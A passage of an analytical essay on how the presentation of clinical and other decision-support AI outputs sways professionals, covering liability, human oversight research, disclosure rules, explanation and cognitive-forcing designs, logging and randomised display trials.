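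Liability gives companies a reason to test their tools for errors that injure people. It gives them much less reason to test the order in which the tools list acceptable options, because a patient would struggle to prove fault, a defect or causation.

### The people who absorb the blame

If the maker is hard to sue, attention tends to fall on the person who used the tool. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure that they had limited power to prevent.

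Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the designers had chosen what the control room displayed, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

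Giorgetti and colleagues fear that doctors could similarly become "liability sponges", taking blame that belongs partly to the hospital that designed the workflow or the company that built the AI. They point out that an X-ray only records the patient's condition, whereas decision support interprets it and may recommend what to do. That is a good reason to share responsibility more widely, though it applies more strongly when the system gives a recommendation than when it only lists facts.

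Crootof and colleagues show how law can encourage this arrangement. Liability rules may lead a company to keep a human in the process to bear the legal consequences. They cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. The US device-law exemption for decision support can have a similar effect. When Duke University developed its sepsis alert system, Sepsis Watch, the team worked with officials to ensure it counted as decision support.

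### How far the critics are right

Green reads most research as suggesting that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and argues that rules that assume otherwise make flawed tools look safe. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify have not eliminated automation bias, and explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

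Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if judges may use it only when they would have reached the same sentence anyway. Any decision support tool has to influence some decisions to be useful, so a professional's duty of independent judgment cannot sensibly mean freedom from its influence.

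The evidence on human oversight is less bleak than Green suggests, at least in medicine. In the four medical studies that recorded clinicians' first answers, clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than it misled them. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, since people can fall short of it and still do better with AI than without it. When the AI alone was no better than the people alone, combining them brought gains.

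Crootof and colleagues would also keep the human, but they want lawmakers to specify the human's role. They warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they assume that adding a person to a machine gives the best of both, without asking what new errors the combination creates. A doctor who is there to correct errors needs time and access to the evidence, while one who is there only to be accountable has to do little more than sign. Much of the law on decision support assumes that the human will correct errors but checks only that someone is accountable.

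Gaube and colleagues defend oversight but warn that poor arrangements can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They describe three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. In the treatment example, the tool has neither failed nor made an error, so a doctor could meet the first two aims and still follow the order of the list.

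Faas and colleagues rely on an earlier account in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The doctor reading the list may have all of these except the knowledge, because they don't know that a different order would have led them to a different choice. They would not learn this by having more authority or being more diligent.

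Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose in *How AI can Learn from the Law* that experts review algorithmic decisions only on appeal, so that scarce human attention goes to a limited number of cases. An appeal also lets the affected person raise something the first decision-maker overlooked. Ji likewise criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional and neglecting the person affected by the decision, who should have room to question it. But before appealing, a patient has to know that something may have gone wrong. The 150 patients in the example received an acceptable treatment and never saw the list.

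## Rules aimed at design and presentation

In the treatment example, neither the 150 patients nor their doctors could tell that the order of a list had changed the treatment. The company that designed the list could find out, and could change the order for every hospital at once. Several remedies apply to the tool, or to how a professional uses it, before the professional makes a decision. Lawmakers and researchers devised most of them for other problems, such as inaccurate models and inattentive users, and some do little about presentation.

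### Disclosing how a tool was built

The most detailed US disclosure rule for clinical AI applies to electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a certification programme for records software. The programme is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to ONC's figures in the Federal Register.

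In January 2024 ONC published new conditions for certified software that offers predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. Since January 2025, developers have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several, including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) adds fairness testing and a maintenance schedule. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Developers must also manage each tool's risks.

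These requirements are about to end. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and published the final rule on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, is expected to save $108.1 million a year.

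In its proposal, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. In 2024 it had predicted that disclosure would lead hospitals to choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had seen no sign of those savings. It also agreed with developers' complaint that the rule applied to them but not to the many other technology companies that sell similar AI.

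The complaint about uneven treatment is sound. The evidence that clinicians ignored the attributes is weaker, because the rule had applied for less than a year and the report came from the developers who had to supply the attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. A label that a purchasing committee reads once can affect thousands of patients.

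Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again at every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a rural clinic may have to accept what the vendor offers. The same concern about bargaining power came up over the programme's privacy and security criteria, which ONC had also planned to remove. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that ONC kept those criteria after most commenters objected.

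For presentation, the most useful attribute is probably the one that names the funder. From an honest entry for Practice Fusion's opioid alert, a hospital would have learned that a drug company had paid for it. The attributes would have helped much less with the chart summary in the emergency case, because they describe how a developer built and tested a model. A model can pass every accuracy test and still put a knee operation on the last line of a summary.

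### Explaining each output

Unlike a source attribute, which describes a tool in general, an explanation covers a single output. For example, a heat map can show which parts of an X-ray a model relied on. The FDA's independent-review criterion and the EU's right to an explanation are both based on the assumption that people judge results better when they can see the reasons for them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023) by asking 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heat map.

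Other cases came with a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The biased models cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heat maps highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but evidently most clinicians did not see it as one.

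Newer systems let doctors question an explanation. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians could trace a patient's risk over time and inspect the factors behind it. Experts used these features to challenge the AI, while junior clinicians used them less and mainly to structure their own analysis. Total task time did not differ significantly, though senior clinicians took slightly longer.

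The junior clinicians' behaviour is a reason for caution. If they organise their thinking around the factors the software lists, the explanation influences them before they have formed their own view, and they are the people least able to notice a missing factor. An explanation is most useful to someone who already has a view to compare it with.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A tool could hide its output until the professional has recorded a first opinion. This is a "cognitive forcing" design, which makes people think before they can rely on a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if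 they asked.

People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. If vendors let customers choose, customers would probably switch the feature off.

The evidence from professionals is less clear. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested both sequences with 70 clinicians using a language model. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two sequences was not significant. The model was usually right, so there was little bad advice that clinicians could have avoided by forming their own opinion first. The radiologists who rated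 mammograms after seeing wrong suggestions did far worse, although that experiment did not compare the two sequences.

A doctor's first opinion can also affect an AI model's advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations with eight models and case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Once a clinician shared a list of possible diagnoses or a plan for tests, the model's advice sometimes improved and sometimes became harmful. A designer who wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor's opinion from the model until it has given its own.

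EU law gives developers of tools for judges a small reason to use this sequence, because the European Commission would exempt a tool that only checks a finished draft.

Deciding first works well for a score or a diagnosis, which can be shown after the doctor has decided. It works badly for a summary, because the doctor needs the summary to form a first opinion, and reading the whole chart beforehand would make the summary unnecessary. The emergency doctor could still have examined the woman and typed three possible causes of her breathlessness before the summary appeared. Typing them takes perhaps half a minute, and a doctor who had typed "blood clot" would have had a reason to look for recent surgery.

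### Showing two answers instead of one

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose a different kind of friction. They criticise software that acts as an oracle by giving one authoritative answer. Their "judicial" software offers two competing diagnoses with a persuasive argument for each, and the doctor decides between them. In one version a single system presents both diagnoses, and in the other a separate system argues for each.

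In their study, medical students and clinicians work through ten cases. The first five come with a single recommendation and the other five with one of the judicial versions. The researchers measure accuracy, confidence and "sense of agency", which is how far participants feel that a decision is their own. They were still collecting data when they published the design in 2025, so the study does not yet show that two answers are better than one. Everyone also sees the single recommendations first, so practice or fatigue could explain a difference between the halves.

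In the agency questionnaire, participants say whether the way the system presented information unduly influenced them. Knowing whether doctors feel steered is useful, but the shoppers who read AI summaries of reviews often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Doctors could likewise follow the order of a list while feeling entirely free.

US device law already favours this format, because the FDA generally treats a list of options as support and a single diagnosis as direction. But one of the two answers still has to appear first, which is the problem in the treatment example. A strong argument for the wrong diagnosis could also persuade a doctor to reject the right one. If the software is right 95% of the time, giving equal space to its second choice makes that choice look as likely as the first.

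The format seems better suited to law, where there are usually real arguments on both sides. In the hypothetical contract dispute, a memo that set out the best case for each side would have had to use the appeal court's ruling to argue for the manufacturer. The lawyer would then have been much less likely to treat the ruling as an afterthought.

### Testing the screen before release

In a usability test, people similar to the intended users carry out realistic tasks with the software while observers record errors, delays and misunderstandings. For example, a test could show whether emergency doctors who read a chart summary under time pressure can later recall that the patient recently had an operation.

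ONC's certification programme includes a usability criterion called safety-enhanced design. ONC proposed removing it in the Federal Register, but the final rule kept it. Gayed reports that developers may now attest that they meet the criterion and no longer have to test the finished product in a laboratory. The FDA's proposed tests of generative tools cover only medical devices, and the SEC has withdrawn its plan to make financial firms check their software for conflicts of interest.

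Tests of this kind are cheap and good at finding obvious failures. If four out of ten doctors miss the operation, the maker should move it. But with only ten doctors, a shift from 45% to 60% in how often they choose a treatment would look like noise. The makers also write the tasks, so a company that has not thought about the order of facts is unlikely to test it.

Participants in a study by Faas and colleagues found it frustrating to check every AI grade. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted the interface to explain what the AI could do and what their own job was. A hospital could test the same approach by marking the summaries most likely to be incomplete. Doctors might then read the unmarked summaries less carefully, so the test would have to include those too.

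### Keeping a record of what the user saw

Investigators can study a tool's influence only if they know what was on the screen. A generative tool may word the same summary differently an hour later, so running it again cannot replace a saved copy. A useful record would contain the exact text and layout, the software version and settings, the time, and whether the professional opened the underlying documents.

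Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk requirements. The Act does not generally require a log to reproduce what was on the screen. A log could therefore record that a patient summary appeared at 02:14 without recording where on the screen it mentioned a knee operation.

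Even simple records can reveal a lot about an AI system, as a US programme shows. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which a patient needs approval before a treatment, in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to records from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. Medicare pays the vendors partly from the savings on denials, so these errors were in the direction that would increase the vendors' pay.

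Those figures compare the AI's answers with the clinicians' answers, so an investigator would also need records of the screens to tell whether the clinicians would have approved even more requests with a different display. But screen records contain sensitive data, take up storage, and let managers monitor how many seconds a doctor spent on each page. Doctors who expect lawyers to read the log may also start opening documents just so the log shows they did.

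### Comparing presentations at random

A randomised comparison can measure how far a presentation changes decisions in practice, which none of these remedies does. The software randomly assigns each new case to one of two displays with the same content, and the hospital counts what professionals decide with each display. Because the assignment is random, a new guideline or a change in a drug's price would affect both groups equally.

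The number of cases depends on the size of the shift. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of patients who receive treatment A under the two displays. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the order made no difference, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real shift of the given size. In the treatment example, *p₁* is 0.45 and *p₂* is 0.60:

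*n* = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2400) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

The hospital would therefore need about 340 cases in total, which a large hospital could collect in weeks for a common condition. Detecting smaller effects would require far more cases.

| Change to detect | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| Treatment A rises from 45% to 60% | about 170 |
| Treatment A rises from 45% to 55% | about 390 |
| Treatment A rises from 45% to 50% | about 1,560 |
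| Missed blood clots fall from 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

The last row matters most for patients. A hospital can learn fairly quickly that a display changes what doctors do, but it takes much longer to learn whether the change prevents harm.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the hospital assigns each doctor to one display, that doctor's habits make their cases resemble one another. With 20 cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the hospital has to multiply the total by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to get about 330 cases per group. Assigning individual patients instead avoids most of this problem, but doctors who see both versions may notice the difference and adjust.

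A regulator could use the method by requiring makers of widely used tools to test a few presentation choices and report the results. The regulator would have to set the sample size, because a test with only 50 cases per group would miss a real shift from 45% to 60% about two times in three, and the maker could then announce that it had found no effect. The regulator would also need to see the test plan in advance. A company that tests twenty harmless details at the 5% level should expect one false alarm, and a company could also hide one real effect among nineteen other results.

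Measuring how much a display shifts doctors' choices does not show which display is better. If treatment A works better, the hospital could keep listing it first. If the treatments are equally good, the software could alternate the order so that neither gains an advantage across the hospital, although the order would still sway individual doctors. The regulator would have little need for a trial if a supplier had paid for the top position.

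A hospital that randomly assigns displays to compare them is experimenting on patients, half of whom might get the worse one. This is a serious ethical objection if there is good reason to think one version is dangerous. For example, no trial should randomly hide a patient's recent operation from emergency doctors to measure how many clots they miss. The objection is much weaker if both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better, because a hospital that picks one untested exposes every patient to the same risk and learns nothing from it. An ethics committee would still have to decide what to tell patients, and how to inform doctors without revealing which display they have.

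Randomized tests of presentation are harder to run outside hospitals. Few law firms settle 340 similar disputes in a year, and a court could not easily justify randomly giving two defendants differently arranged summaries. Legal researchers would have to use closed cases with volunteer lawyers and judges, and accept the weaknesses of vignettes. Banks could run these tests more easily because they can test loan officers on past applications.

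Test results also go out of date, because the maker may replace the model and users' habits may change. A single test before launch measures only how new users respond. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm many times.

### AMIA's proposed policy

AMIA wants to combine several of these remedies, with oversight of a tool's design, approval and monitoring as well as review by the treating doctor. Patients and clinicians would help design and refine the tool, and named people would take responsibility when the model changed.

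At a minimum, AMIA calls for openness about training data and model design, clear statements of a tool's uses and limits, clinical validation, and monitoring after release. It also wants labels like those on drugs, with indications and contraindications. A contraindication could be a practical way to deal with how a tool presents information. For example, a maker might state that doctors should not rely on the tool's chart summary alone for patients with sudden breathlessness. People, not only a second AI, would have to review the system's explanations and documentation.

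AMIA prefers consistent federal law to differing state rules and proposes a partnership of agencies, companies, health systems and patients to vet policy. It also wants Medicare's innovation centre to study how people and AI work together, including the burden on clinicians' attention.

The proposal covers the stages at which somebody could have noticed the misplaced knee operation in the chart summary. A design group of emergency doctors might have asked for recent surgery to appear at the top, and a monitoring team might have noticed missed clots. But the proposal doesn't specify a test of how information is presented, and it keeps the usual assumption that a tool is less risky when a clinician stands between it and the patient. Applied strictly, that assumption would make the chart summary one of the lowest priorities for attention. The proposal also asks hospitals to have more expert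 staff just as ONC is withdrawing the federal requirement through which such staff got much of their information.

### The case against more rules

The first drawback of these rules is that they can delay useful tools. At the detection rates in the Swedish screening trial, AI support would find about 67 more cancers for every 1,000 women who have the disease. A rule that held back a tool this good for a year to perfect its display would probably do more harm than the imperfect display. With language models, the problem recurs at each update, since a maker that had to retest every time might leave hospitals with an older and worse model.

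The second is the cost of compliance. The $108.1 million a year that the health department expects to save is small for American medicine, but compliance costs fall hardest on small developers. A large record vendor can run trials at hundreds of hospitals, while a new company with a better summariser may have no hospital to test it in. Rules on presentation could therefore protect established products with poor presentation from better new ones.

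More safeguards also mean more interruptions. Doctors who see too many warnings start to dismiss them unread (alert fatigue), and they could come to click through a required first-opinion box too. Time pressure can also lead to the opposite of automation bias. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians with a heavy mental load were more likely to protect their autonomy by rejecting an algorithm's advice, sometimes to their patients' detriment.

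The strongest objection, I think, concerns the loss of useful advice, and would sit oddly with any rule that simply made tools more cautious.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians that compared working alone, seeing all of an AI's predictions, and seeing the predictions with some potentially harmful ones withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had.

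Requiring descriptive wording everywhere would have a similar drawback, because it would weaken good advice as well as bad, as it did in the crisis-hotline experiment. *SimClinician* also cites work in which assertive recommendations did better than conservative ones on medical tasks where the main danger is missing a case.

These remedies differ widely in the burden they impose. Removing a firm's revenue as a factor in a fund ranking costs the client nothing and needs no trial. Moving recent operations to the top of an emergency summary takes a few lines of space. Forcing a doctor to record an opinion before reading each summary could take an hour of a busy shift, and would need much better evidence than a study of 199 people choosing ingredients online.
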